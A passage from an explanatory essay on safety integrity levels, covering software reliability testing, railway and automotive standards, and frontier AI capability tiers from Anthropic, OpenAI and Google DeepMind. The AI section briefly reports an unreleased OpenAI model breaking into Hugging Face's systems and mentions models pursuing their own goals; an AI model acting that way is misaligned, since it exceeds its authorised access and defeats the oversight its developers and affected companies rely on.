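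Designers can also ask separate teams to write different versions of a program and use the output that most versions produce. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each run once a second and fail on one execution in a million. The system fails about once in 100 million hours if the versions fail independently, but it could fail as often as once in 100 hours if they tend to fail together.

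The benefit therefore depends on the versions failing independently, which is as hard to test as the system itself. Suppose each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and joint failures occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour. A century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. Engineers who concluded that the versions were independent would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. One explanation, offered by Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one team is more likely to defeat another. They accept that multiple versions improve reliability, though by much less than engineers would calculate by assuming independence.

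They also considered combining these kinds of evidence. A good development record followed by a long test without failures justifies more confidence than either alone, but they found that the improvement was not dramatic, and they needed to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Neither paper shows that real systems miss their targets. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that ran complex software and reportedly stayed within three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that a developer who achieved an extremely low failure rate would not know it until the product had been used for a very long time. Butler and Finelli limit their argument to rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which covers SIL 3 and SIL 4. They call rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ "moderate reliability", a range that includes SIL 1 and SIL 2. They also make an exception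 for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, even the ten-hour flight target would need only about 1.3 years of testing.

### Can anyone show SIL 1?

Thomas extends the objection to SIL 1, the lowest level. He estimates that even "heroic" testing is unlikely to demonstrate a rate better than 10⁻⁴ per hour at 99% confidence, which is ten times the highest rate SIL 1 permits. Ladkin, however, thinks the best current methods can show that a system meets SIL 1, but that showing a higher level requires proving the software perfect, which is feasible only for simple programs.

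The number of units explains much of this difference. A rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour requires 46,000 clean hours, or just over five years on one unit, which is a plausible limit for a test laboratory. In *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013), the evidence comes from customers instead. Ladkin imagines a supplier of temperature sensors that has installed 100 units over the past year and has collected a little over half a million hours of data without a failure. That is enough for SIL 1 at 99% confidence. (Ladkin gives the confidence as 95%, but his later tables with Littlewood have the correct figure.)

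By the same arithmetic, Ladkin's own limit depends on how many units are sold. About 525 units running for a year would provide enough hours for SIL 2, and 52,500 enough for SIL 4. Specialist equipment might never reach that total, but a part fitted to every car of a popular model could reach it within a few years, provided that its software stayed the same and its maker detected every failure.

More units do not settle the whole dispute, because Thomas writes about testing, while Ladkin's hours come from people who already rely on the product. People must use the first hundred sensors before there is any evidence that the sensors meet SIL 1. Thomas would also count failures from every cause, including wrong data and deliberate interference, which may be more frequent at some sites than at others.

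Thomas proposes relaxing the targets. He believes that systems rarely achieve the current ones, but that these are stricter than safety requires because most failures do not cause accidents. He would accept only independently reviewed proof or statistically valid testing as evidence that a system meets a safety requirement. He would require the main stakeholders to agree explicitly to any compromise, including who would be liable for an accident.

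### SIL 4 equipment on the railways

Railways have used computer-based signalling long enough to try the calculation at SIL 4. In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (2019), Short, a retired engineer, added up the operating hours of equipment that meets SIL 4 or has a good claim to do so. Short used published figures, mostly from manufacturers' data sheets.

| Equipment | Estimated equipment-hours |
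|---|---|
| On-board units of the European train control system | 300 million |
| SSI interlockings | 150 million |
| Westrace interlockings | 150 million |
| LockTrac L90 interlockings | 60 million |
| Elektra interlockings | 50 million |
| Total | 710 million |

An interlocking prevents signals and points from giving two trains conflicting routes. For most systems, Short knew only a start date and a later total, and assumed steady growth between them. For LockTrac L90, he had to infer the number of interlockings from the number of signals they controlled. He cut the figure for on-board units from 900 million hours to a third of that, because trains don't run all day and the source counted vehicles under contract.

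Short found no reports of an accident caused by an unsafe failure of this equipment, and he reasoned that such an accident would have attracted wide publicity. Zero accidents would give a rate of zero, which is too optimistic, so he followed a common practice in risk assessment and assumed one accident. Over 710 million hours, that is a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

A safety integrity level, however, limits the rate of dangerous failures, most of which do not end in an accident. For example, a signal may wrongly show green when no other train is nearby. Short had almost no data on such failures, so he used the ratio of incidents to accidents for trains that pass red signals. In Britain between 1992 and 2001, trains passed red signals in potentially dangerous circumstances just over 200 times a year, and four accidents resulted over the whole period, or about one per 500 incidents. Short used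 a range of 100 to 1,000 incidents per accident to allow for differences between railways. He rounded the accident rate to 10⁻⁹ per hour and multiplied it by this range, which gave between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour, the SIL 2 band.

Short attributed this result largely to missing data. His total left out most types of interlocking, axle counters (which detect trains on a section of track), the remote units that connect interlockings to signals, and metro systems. He conjectured that the rate would fall to about 10⁻⁸, at the edge of SIL 4, if the true number of interlocking-hours were double his figure and there were 25 axle counters and 25 remote units for every interlocking. He said more data was needed to confirm this.

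The SIL 2 figure is an upper limit, so it does not show that SIL 4 equipment performs only as well as SIL 2 equipment. The limit is weak because assuming one accident is equivalent to using the testing bound at only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the numerator is 3, which raises the accident rate to 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour and the range for unsafe failures to roughly 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4 × 10⁻⁶, mostly in the SIL 1 band. The conjectured rate, 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ before rounding, would become 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, or SIL 3.

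The borrowed ratio is just as uncertain. Short argues that the same defences, such as an empty track or an alert driver, apply whether a driver passes a red signal or is shown a false green. But a driver who passes a red signal may notice the mistake, while a driver with a false green has no reason to brake. If false greens lead to accidents more often, each accident implies fewer failures, and the equipment fails less often than Short's figures suggest.

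Direct failure data could show whether systems meet their targets, but railways and suppliers do not publish them. Short knew first-hand of two unsafe failures in service and a third during testing before a system opened. If the two in service were the only ones in his 710 million hours, the rate would be about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, well within SIL 4. He could not know how many others there were, and noted that nobody may notice a signal that briefly shows the wrong colour on an empty line.

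Even good data would not show whether the standards were responsible for a low failure rate. SSI dates from 1985 and Elektra from 1989, before the European railway standards. Short includes them because the standards largely codified what good engineers already did. That is reasonable for a study of signalling equipment, but a low failure rate would then reflect an engineering tradition and not specifically the rules for SIL 4. Adding up the hours of five products also hides differences between them. Elektra's 50 million hours alone are too few to show even an accident rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour at 95% confidence.

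### Later statistical methods

Daniels and Tudor argue that aviation's safety record over nearly 30 years under DO-178B and its successor shows that those standards are sufficient, and therefore think the situation is better than Littlewood and Strigini described in 1993. Short cites Shooman's analysis of US aviation databases, which suggested failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour for software that could contribute to a catastrophe. These records show that extremely reliable software exists. A regulator deciding on a new aircraft has no such record for its software and must assume that the new software resembles the software already flying.

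Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument and found it still valid. Some requirements had become even harder to check. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had needed a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁷, while a newer reactor design needed 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini said they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show, because the limit depends on the system and the money available. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but these tests raised a new doubt about whether the simulator and the program that judges the results were correct.

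They also suggested that evidence about development methods is better used to judge whether software has any faults. Such methods aim to prevent and remove faults, so following them is evidence that the software may have none, but little evidence of how often faulty software fails.

If an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no dangerous faults, the chance that it never fails dangerously is at least 90%, however long it runs. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) combines this idea with gradual deployment. Flight tests before certification might amount to 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million. No test programme could support a prediction for an aircraft type's whole life, but the regulator initially needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they support a prediction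 for a larger fleet over the next six.

Conservative Bayesian inference quantifies this kind of reasoning. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain that an ordinary Bayesian assessor must specify a complete set of beliefs about the failure rate, many of which may be hard to defend. A conservative assessor specifies only beliefs supported by strong evidence. The method then considers every complete set of beliefs consistent with those and reports the least favourable conclusion.

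For example, suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system has no dangerous faults, claims nothing else, and then sees the system run for a year without failing. Salako and Muhammad's formula gives at least a 97% chance that it will run for another year without failing and at least a 93% chance that it will run for another ten. The observer in the 1993 paper, who has no opinion, would put those chances at 50% and 9%.

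Most of the improvement comes from the initial 90% belief, which somebody has to justify. Bishop's SIL 1 project suggests that following a standard's methods is not enough to justify it. The approach is still useful because the assessor has to state the belief openly, so others can challenge it.

The conclusions are also conservative only if the statistical model is right. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence between successive demands had a significant effect. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found a similar problem with incomplete records. In their example, a monitor in a self-driving car either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. A log might record four failures in 50,000 decisions without distinguishing needless interventions from dangerous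 manoeuvres that the monitor allowed. They show that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to interpret it cautiously.

Experience from one setting may also add little in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example in which an assessor starts with 80% confidence in an autonomous vehicle. After 200 failure-free driving scenarios in a new setting, the conservative confidence is 84.4%. Another 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raise it only to about 90%, and by then it has almost stopped rising.

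### Software "proven in use"

IEC 61508 lets a developer reuse existing software on the strength of its operating history, which it calls "proven in use". The current edition requires only that the new use be "sufficiently similar" to the old one. Ladkin returns to the temperature sensor to show how this can go wrong. The sensor has run for half a million hours without a failure, but almost all of them were in moderate conditions. A new plant exposes it to extreme heat for several hours a day. The sensor's replacement chips report more errors in that heat, and the reports overflow a storage area. The software then crashes about once every two weeks, while SIL 1 permits one dangerous failure in more than ten years.

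In the story, the supplier fixes the fault, analyses the software thoroughly and collects another half a million failure-free hours in the harsher conditions. A customer then asks for SIL 2, which needs at least 3 million hours, and the supplier says this will take two or three years. A competitor with poorer records and less analysis follows the standard's development rules, obtains a SIL 2 assessment and wins the order. The example is invented, but it shows a real weakness in the incentives, because a supplier who takes the failure rate seriously can lose to one who relies on the prescribed methods.

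Thomas wanted the IEC to withdraw "proven in use" altogether. Ladkin called the provisions inadequate but still wanted workable rules, and admitted that nobody knew how to satisfy the statistical requirements while reaching practical decisions about existing software. According to a 2022 message to the system safety mailing list, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, almost everyone agreed that the annex on operating history was insufficient, but there was much disagreement about what to add. The third edition revises the annex with new wording, explanations and examples, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*.

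## Why do standards give the same function different levels?

Different standards use different facts about the hazard to set a function's target level, so the same function can be SIL 2 under IEC 61508 and level 4, the highest, under an older set of rules for cars. Analysts who apply the same standard to the same hazard also disagree, sometimes by two or three levels.

### The facts behind each level

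Redmill compares three standards from the 1990s. IEC 61508 derives a level from the gap between the current risk and the tolerable risk, as in the pressure vessel example. The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA), a UK body, considered the eventual outcome of a failure on the road too speculative to rate. Its 1994 guidelines for vehicle software instead rate how well the occupants could still control the vehicle in the worst case. A failure that makes the vehicle uncontrollable requires level 4, one that makes it difficult to control requires level 3, and so on down to level 0 for a nuisance. Each level also has an acceptable failure rate, but only in words, from "extremely improbable" at level 4 to "reasonably possible" at level 0. MISRA gave no numbers because nobody could measure low software failure rates with confidence.

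The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Defence Standard 00-56, 1996) starts from the severity of the accident. If only one function guards against a "catastrophic" accident, that function must meet SIL 4. For a "critical" accident it must meet SIL 3, and for a "marginal" one SIL 2. If a second function guards against the same accident, its level also depends on how likely the first is to fail.

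Defence Standard 00-56 also caps the reliability a developer may claim. The failure of a SIL 4 function counts as no rarer than "remote", and that of a SIL 3 function as no rarer than "occasional", however reliable engineers believe the function to be. In Redmill's example, a developer wants to reduce a catastrophic risk from "probable" to "improbable". Because "improbable" is rarer than "remote", one SIL 4 function is not enough and the developer has to add a second. Froome (1994), writing about an interim version, explains that the caps enforce designs that resist design faults and common-cause failures. The ministry later turned to safety cases instead, as Hamilton describes in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*.

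Carmakers now use ISO 26262, which dates from 2011 and has a second edition from 2018. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, the most demanding. Below A is QM, for "quality management", where the standard sets no special requirements. An analyst rates each hazardous event on three scales, which Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, set out as follows:

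| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries | A few times a year | At least 90% can avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Once a month or more | Fewer than 90% can avoid harm |
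| 4 | – | Almost every drive | – |

The level follows from the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). A lower sum, or a zero on any scale, gives QM. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists unintended airbag deployment as an example of ASIL D, a brake light outage as ASIL B and the loss of both rear lights as ASIL A. Some functions will get a higher level as automation leaves drivers less able to take over.

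Adding the ratings is mechanical, but assigning them still depends on expert judgement, as *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirms. The analyst never calculates how much risk the function has to remove. *Risk Management Core* (2023) describes ISO 26262 as merging risk reduction and integrity into one step, whereas IEC 61508 keeps them separate.

Civil aviation's letters run the other way, from A down to E. Menon, Iacovelli and Kirner write in *Using SIL Arithmetic to Design Safe and Secure Systems* that under DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, the letter depends on a safety assessment of a failure's effects.

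### One function under several schemes

Suppose a function keeps a vehicle on the road when it starts to skid. The vehicle needs the function once every ten years, each failure of the function at that moment kills one person, and the tolerable rate is 2 such accidents in 10,000 years. These figures are illustrative.

Under IEC 61508, the maximum probability of failure on demand is 0.0002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.002, or one failure in 500 demands. That is SIL 2. The other schemes need different facts:

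| Scheme | What determines the level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Demand rate and tolerable accident rate | SIL 2 |
| Defence Standard 00-56 (1996) | Severity, if one death is "critical" and no other function guards against it | SIL 3 |
| MISRA (1994) | Control of the vehicle, if the skid makes it uncontrollable | Level 4 |
| ISO 26262 | S3 + E1 + C3 = 7 | ASIL A |

In aviation, the letter would depend on how the safety assessment classed the effect of losing the function.

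The scales have no common unit, so ASIL A is not simply a weaker requirement than SIL 2. But some of the difference is real, because MISRA calls for failures to be "extremely improbable", while the IEC calculation accepts one in every 500 skids. The two car schemes put the same function at opposite ends of their scales, mainly because MISRA ignores how rarely the vehicle skids. If nine in ten drivers could recover from the skid, ISO 26262 would set no special requirements.

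The schemes also respond differently when the facts change. If the vehicle skidded once a year, IEC 61508 would require SIL 3, but the defence and MISRA levels would stay the same. If each failure killed several people, and the assessors called that "catastrophic", the defence standard would require SIL 4. ISO 26262 would still give ASIL A, because its severity scale stops at a fatal injury. The IEC 61508 level would change only if the tolerable rate changed.

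A scheme that ignores frequency is too strict when a hazard is rare, but it does not rely on an estimate that may be wrong. Assuming low demand puts a function in the more lenient column of the IEC table, and Redmill points out that a developer may struggle to justify even that assumption because it is close to the limit of what testing can show.

### Combining two parts

Standards also disagree about the level that two parts can reach together. Defence Standard 00-56 let a developer build a SIL 4 function from two independent SIL 3 parts, provided the component combining their outputs was also SIL 4. Someone told Redmill that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3" under IEC 61508. He objected that the defence rule did not apply to other standards, and that generalising it was dangerous even within 00-56, which had strict conditions on independence.

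The conditions matter because most of the benefit of redundancy comes from the parts failing independently. Suppose each part fails on one demand in 1,000. If a tenth of each part's failures also disable the other, perhaps because both use the same power supply, the pair fails on about one demand in 10,000 and only just reaches SIL 4. The pair also cannot be more dependable than the component that combines their outputs.

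Other standards now have their own rules for combining levels. For hardware, IEC 61508 starts with the level of the highest-rated channel and adds levels according to how many faults the arrangement can tolerate, up to a limit, as Menon and colleagues explain. ISO 26262 works in the opposite direction and lets a developer split one requirement between independent parts. An ASIL D requirement may become two at B, or one at C and one at A; an ASIL C requirement, one at B and one at A; and an ASIL B requirement, two at A. If A counts as 1 and D as 4, the parts always add up to the original. Two ASIL B parts can therefore support a function two levels higher, whereas the defence standard allowed a step of only one.

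A combined level also holds only while both parts work. Menon and colleagues describe a drone whose communication link is a SIL 2 function built from two SIL 1 programs. If the drone's computer runs short of resources and drops one program, the link still works, but its assurance falls to SIL 1.

### Choosing a method within one standard

IEC 61508 offers several ways to find a level. In a risk matrix, the analyst picks a likelihood and a severity and reads the level from the cell where they meet. A risk graph adds other factors, such as how often people are present. In layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), the analyst multiplies the frequency of an initial fault by the failure probability of each independent protection, then compares the result with the tolerable rate, as in the earlier relief valve calculation.

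Fearnley, a process safety consultant, reports in *Where are your SIL assessments now?* that industry no longer considers the matrix best practice. Risk graphs and LOPA give essentially the same level if a company calibrates them alike. However, LOPA gives a specific figure, while a graph gives only a band, so a cautious designer has to aim for the strict end of the band. The graphs Fearnley describes also offer just two values, 1 and 0.1, for the probability that somebody is close enough to be hurt. The right value along a remote pipeline may be 0.01, in which case the graph overstates the risk.

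The estimate of how often somebody is within range can decide the level. If somebody is always within range, a plant function with the same rates as the skid function may fail on one demand in 500. If somebody is there on only a tenth of the occasions, the limit relaxes to one in 50, which is SIL 1. At one occasion in a hundred, it relaxes to one in five, and the function needs no SIL. Fearnley has seen companies claim such low figures because they planned to restrict access, and then found that the restriction was a line on the ground. An alarm can also invalidate the estimate if the plant responds by sending an operator to look, because the operator will then be near the hazard.

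Many companies had to make these judgements after the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, when the authorities asked operators of similar sites to assess their protection against overfilling. Regulators found fundamental errors in a sample of the assessments, according to UKOPA (2008), the association of UK pipeline operators. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009), written for the HSE, examined seven of the studies. Data quality and rigour varied widely. Some analysts divided an initial fault into several steps and multiplied their probabilities as if the steps were independent, which could make the fault look unrealistically rare. Only one study tested how much its result depended on its assumptions, and it varied only one number. Most of the studies still recommended high-integrity protection, which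 Chambers and colleagues considered sensible given the problems.

Even an expert can misuse the tables. Redmill illustrates the IEC method with equipment that fails dangerously at 10⁻² per hour, where the tolerable rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour. He divides the tolerable rate by the failure rate to get 10⁻⁷, treats this as an hourly rate and gets SIL 2. But 10⁻⁷ is a probability of failure per demand, and the hourly table applies here because the equipment would need the safety function about 100 times a year. At that frequency, a demand would follow within days of the function failing, so nearly every failure would lead to an accident unless someone noticed it first. The function could therefore fail only about as often as the tolerable accident rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which requires SIL 4.

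### How far analysts differ

Khastgir and colleagues ran a workshop with 12 car-safety practitioners, eight of whom had taken part in international committee discussions on ISO 26262. Three groups of four rated two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. The groups rated the first event, a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, ASIL A, B and C. In a second round, after some members had swapped groups, two groups chose C and the third chose QM, three levels lower. Ratings for the other event, unintended braking, ranged from QM to B in the first round and from QM to A in the second.

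Khastgir and colleagues then handed out written rules for rating severity and controllability. In the next round, the groups still gave three different levels for each event. In the last round, all the groups chose ASIL A for the braking, but they never agreed on a level for the collision. The organisers had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose the highest class. For the collision, exposure ratings varied more than those for severity or controllability.

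ISO 26262 itself allows some of this variation. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that exposure can mean how often a situation arises or what share of the operating time it occupies. A manoeuvre that takes a few seconds on almost every drive is in the highest class by frequency but in a lower one by duration, and a difference of one class can change the ASIL by a letter. The German car industry's association has compiled a catalogue of driving situations with exposure ratings. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) warns that even with good tables, ratings vary between analysts and when one analyst repeats the work, and treats this as a reason to rate pessimistically.

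Twelve people are a small sample, and the pod was an awkward case because it had no steering wheel to control it with. Wu and colleagues report much closer agreement. Two engineers independently reviewed each of 3,000 industrial cases and agreed on about 90% of the entries before a senior engineer settled the rest. But all the cases concerned one malfunction, unintended drive force, and the reviewers had trained on shared definitions and difficult examples. They were also checking existing analyses rather than writing their own. Such training probably makes ratings more consistent within a team, but a second company with its own training could be equally consistent and reach different levels.

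*From risks to requirements* (Malm, Venho-Ahonen and colleagues, 2015) reports a larger experiment on machinery, which collected 299 ratings of 18 hazards, nine from mobile work machines and nine from a robot cell. Participants rated each hazard under two machinery standards. IEC 62061 gives a SIL, while ISO 13849-1 gives a "performance level" from a to e, where b and c correspond to SIL 1, d to SIL 2 and e to SIL 3. The two standards gave equivalent results in only 152 of the 299 ratings. IEC 62061 was stricter in 97 and more lenient in 50.

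Under IEC 62061, 13% of the ratings came out as SIL 1, compared with 42% under ISO 13849-1. Much of this gap comes from the scoring tables. In IEC 62061, the highest severity score leads to at least SIL 2, whatever the analyst enters for frequency or the chance of escape. Half the outcomes in ISO 13849-1 correspond to SIL 1.

People also disagreed when they used the same table. For a robot that might drop a product, six of the 17 answers under IEC 62061 were SIL 0, meaning almost no risk, five were SIL 1, five were SIL 2 and one was SIL 3. The experiment exaggerates the problem somewhat, because participants typically spent about 40 minutes on all nine work machine hazards and had only short descriptions of them. Under ISO 13849-1, they came closer to the expected level when the description was easier to read. Still, *Risk estimation studies in the context of a machine control function* (Hietikko,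 Malm and Alanen, 2011) also found that groups reached different results for the same function.

Disagreement about the right level allows commercial pressure to influence the choice. Engineers surveyed by Malm and colleagues estimated that raising an existing SIL 1 product to SIL 2 would take about 80% more money or effort on average, though individual estimates varied greatly. Khastgir and colleagues believe such costs push the car industry towards lower ASILs and can bias the ratings.

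### Functions that limit harm

Better training and clearer tables would not help if failure probability were the wrong measure. Jahanian (2025), in *PFD or PDF*, argues that it is the wrong measure for functions that mitigate harm. A preventive function either stops the dangerous event or does not, but a mitigation function acts after the event and can partly succeed. Jahanian's example is a smoke damper with ten independent modules, all of which should open in a fire. If only four open, they still remove some of the smoke.

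To calculate a failure probability, the analyst has to decide how many stuck modules count as a failure, and this choice can change the level even when the equipment stays the same. Suppose each module sticks on one demand in a hundred. If one stuck module counts as a failure, the damper fails on 9.6% of demands and is SIL 1. If two must stick, it fails on 0.43% of demands and is SIL 2. If three must stick, it fails on 0.011% of demands and is SIL 3.

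IEC 61508 does cover mitigation functions. It tells analysts to consider only the extra harm that occurs when the function does not work, but Jahanian objects that it gives no details of how to do so. Jahanian would replace the single probability with a distribution over every degree of failure and summarise it by its average. In the damper, an average of 1% of the modules stick, wherever anyone draws the line. The analyst then estimates the average severity of the outcome and calculates:

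expected risk = frequency of the hazardous event × expected severity

The design is acceptable if the result is no higher than the tolerable risk. This removes the arbitrary line, but it also removes the SIL, which the standard uses to choose development methods. The calculation covers only random failures, so it gives no guidance on software.

An average can also hide a rare but severe failure. If the ten modules shared a power supply that failed on one demand in a hundred, the average share of modules failing to open would again be 1%, but all ten would fail together. The two designs get different results only if the analyst treats ten stuck modules as more than ten times as bad as one.

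### When the scales have to match

None of these standards states that its levels match another's. The IEC expected sectors to write their own rules, and Malm and colleagues argue that a rating method needs calibrating to the risks of a particular industry. A carmaker deciding whether the brakes or the rear lights deserve more effort needs to rank its own functions consistently, but it doesn't need to know how an ASIL compares with a level in a chemical plant.

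This defence is weaker when two scales cover the same machine. A machine builder can choose between IEC 62061 and ISO 13849-1, which gave different results about half the time in the experiment. For earth-moving machinery, a third standard, ISO 15998-2, uses a graph similar to that of ISO 13849-1 but sets requirements one step lower.

The defence fails when suppliers sell the same part to several industries. The announcement of CTRL OS, a Linux-based operating system, claimed both SIL 3 and ASIL D, as if one assessment could satisfy both scales even though they derive their levels differently. Redmill warned that people are likely to misunderstand a SIL unless the speaker names the standard, and he called for standards to harmonise the concept. A carmaker that buys an industrial pressure sensor marked "SIL 2" cannot convert the mark into an ASIL and has to assess the sensor again for its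 own vehicle.

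## How do frontier AI tiers work, and how closely do they resemble integrity levels?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer, so its developer cannot list in advance everything that people will do with it. Since 2023 developers have published policies that describe dangerous abilities a model might acquire and link each one to stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

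The policies began as voluntary commitments, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now requires large developers to publish a safety framework of this kind. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are also expected to define risk tiers. OpenAI (2026) applied parts of its existing policy to both sets of rules.

### From a dangerous ability to a set of safeguards

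A developer begins with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could contribute to a disaster. In a common example, someone with basic scientific training uses a model's advice to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for tracking a capability closely. There must be a plausible route from the capability to harm, and OpenAI must be able to test for the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

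The developer then sets a capability threshold, which describes how capable a model would have to be for the threat to become serious. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff trace the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and define the threshold as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause it.

Next, the developer tests the model. Attackers will try to get as much out of a model as they can, so OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses a request, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. It starts with automated tests, and for each one it chooses in advance a score that would indicate the model may have reached the threshold. The tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the agent. If the scores are inconclusive, OpenAI can ask experts to probe the model by hand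 or commission laboratory studies. The final decision depends on "holistic judgment" as well as the scores.

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each of its main thresholds to leave a margin. A model that reaches the alert threshold might cross the main one before the next scheduled assessment, so staff examine it more closely and plan a response. If they conclude that the model is still far from the main threshold, they may adjust the alert threshold.

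Once a model reaches the threshold itself, the developer applies two kinds of safeguards. Deployment safeguards limit what people can get from the model, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and checking users' identities. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A thief who copies the weights can remove the refusals and run the model without monitoring. The developer then judges whether the safeguards are good enough, decides whether to release the model, and repeats the process when a later version is substantially more capable.

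### Three schemes

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, which grade how laboratories contain dangerous pathogens. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined an ASL as a set of safeguards and labelled capabilities separately. A model had the "CBRN-3" capability if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards, which had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the weights from theft by non-state attackers. "CBRN-4" meant the ability to substantially help a state's weapons programme. Anthropic expected it to require ASL-4, but had not yet written the details of that level.

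Each ASL had separate standards for deployment and security, and a threshold could raise one without the other. For example, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher needed only ASL-3 security and a written argument that Anthropic had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic had to do a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources used to develop a model, or after six months of accumulated improvements. It used the levels until February 2026, when it replaced them with written arguments.

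OpenAI has two grades, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI, a High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical one opens a new route with no ready precedent. A High model must have adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model must also have them during development, because it could do damage inside the company or after a theft. Earlier editions of OpenAI's framework also had "low" and "medium" grades, but the company dropped them because they had no practical effect on its work.

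The latest edition is version 2, dated 15 April 2025. It specified no safeguards for Critical models and called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had written them. The first test of this rule came in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Around the same time, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

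OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and keeping its largest planned training run on hold. It also set stricter rules for isolating its research systems from the internet and extended its monitoring. Some work on Astra continued under the new rules, while many other tasks stayed paused until they complied. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical grade on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections. OpenAI therefore worked out some of the protections for its highest tier while it was deciding whether a model belonged there. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)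 reported that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023.

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 of its framework, published on 17 April 2026, has five. Three concern misuse for weapons, cyber attacks and manipulating people's beliefs and behaviour. Of the other two, one is for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research and the other is for a model that could replace any team of Google researchers working on AI capabilities. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found that version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September.

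Each Critical Capability Level has a recommended security level, adapted from a scale by RAND, a US research organisation. The three misuse thresholds call for level 2+, which is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The threshold for accelerating AI research calls for level 3, and the threshold for fully automating it calls for level 4. For deployment, Google DeepMind prescribes a process instead of a list of safeguards. Staff develop safeguards, test them and estimate the remaining risk, and an internal body decides whether that risk is acceptable. If a model is at a Critical Capability Level, staff must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

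### Grading the danger or the protection

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York call Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's tiers a "potential analogue" of safety integrity levels. Both kinds of scale have a few ordered grades and attach stricter measures to the higher ones, but they differ in most other respects.

| | Safety integrity level | Frontier AI tier |
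|---|---|---|
| Object of the grade | One defined safety function | A general-purpose model, in one area of risk |
| Trigger | How much protection the function must provide | What the model could do without safeguards |
| Failure rate | A numerical band for each level | None |
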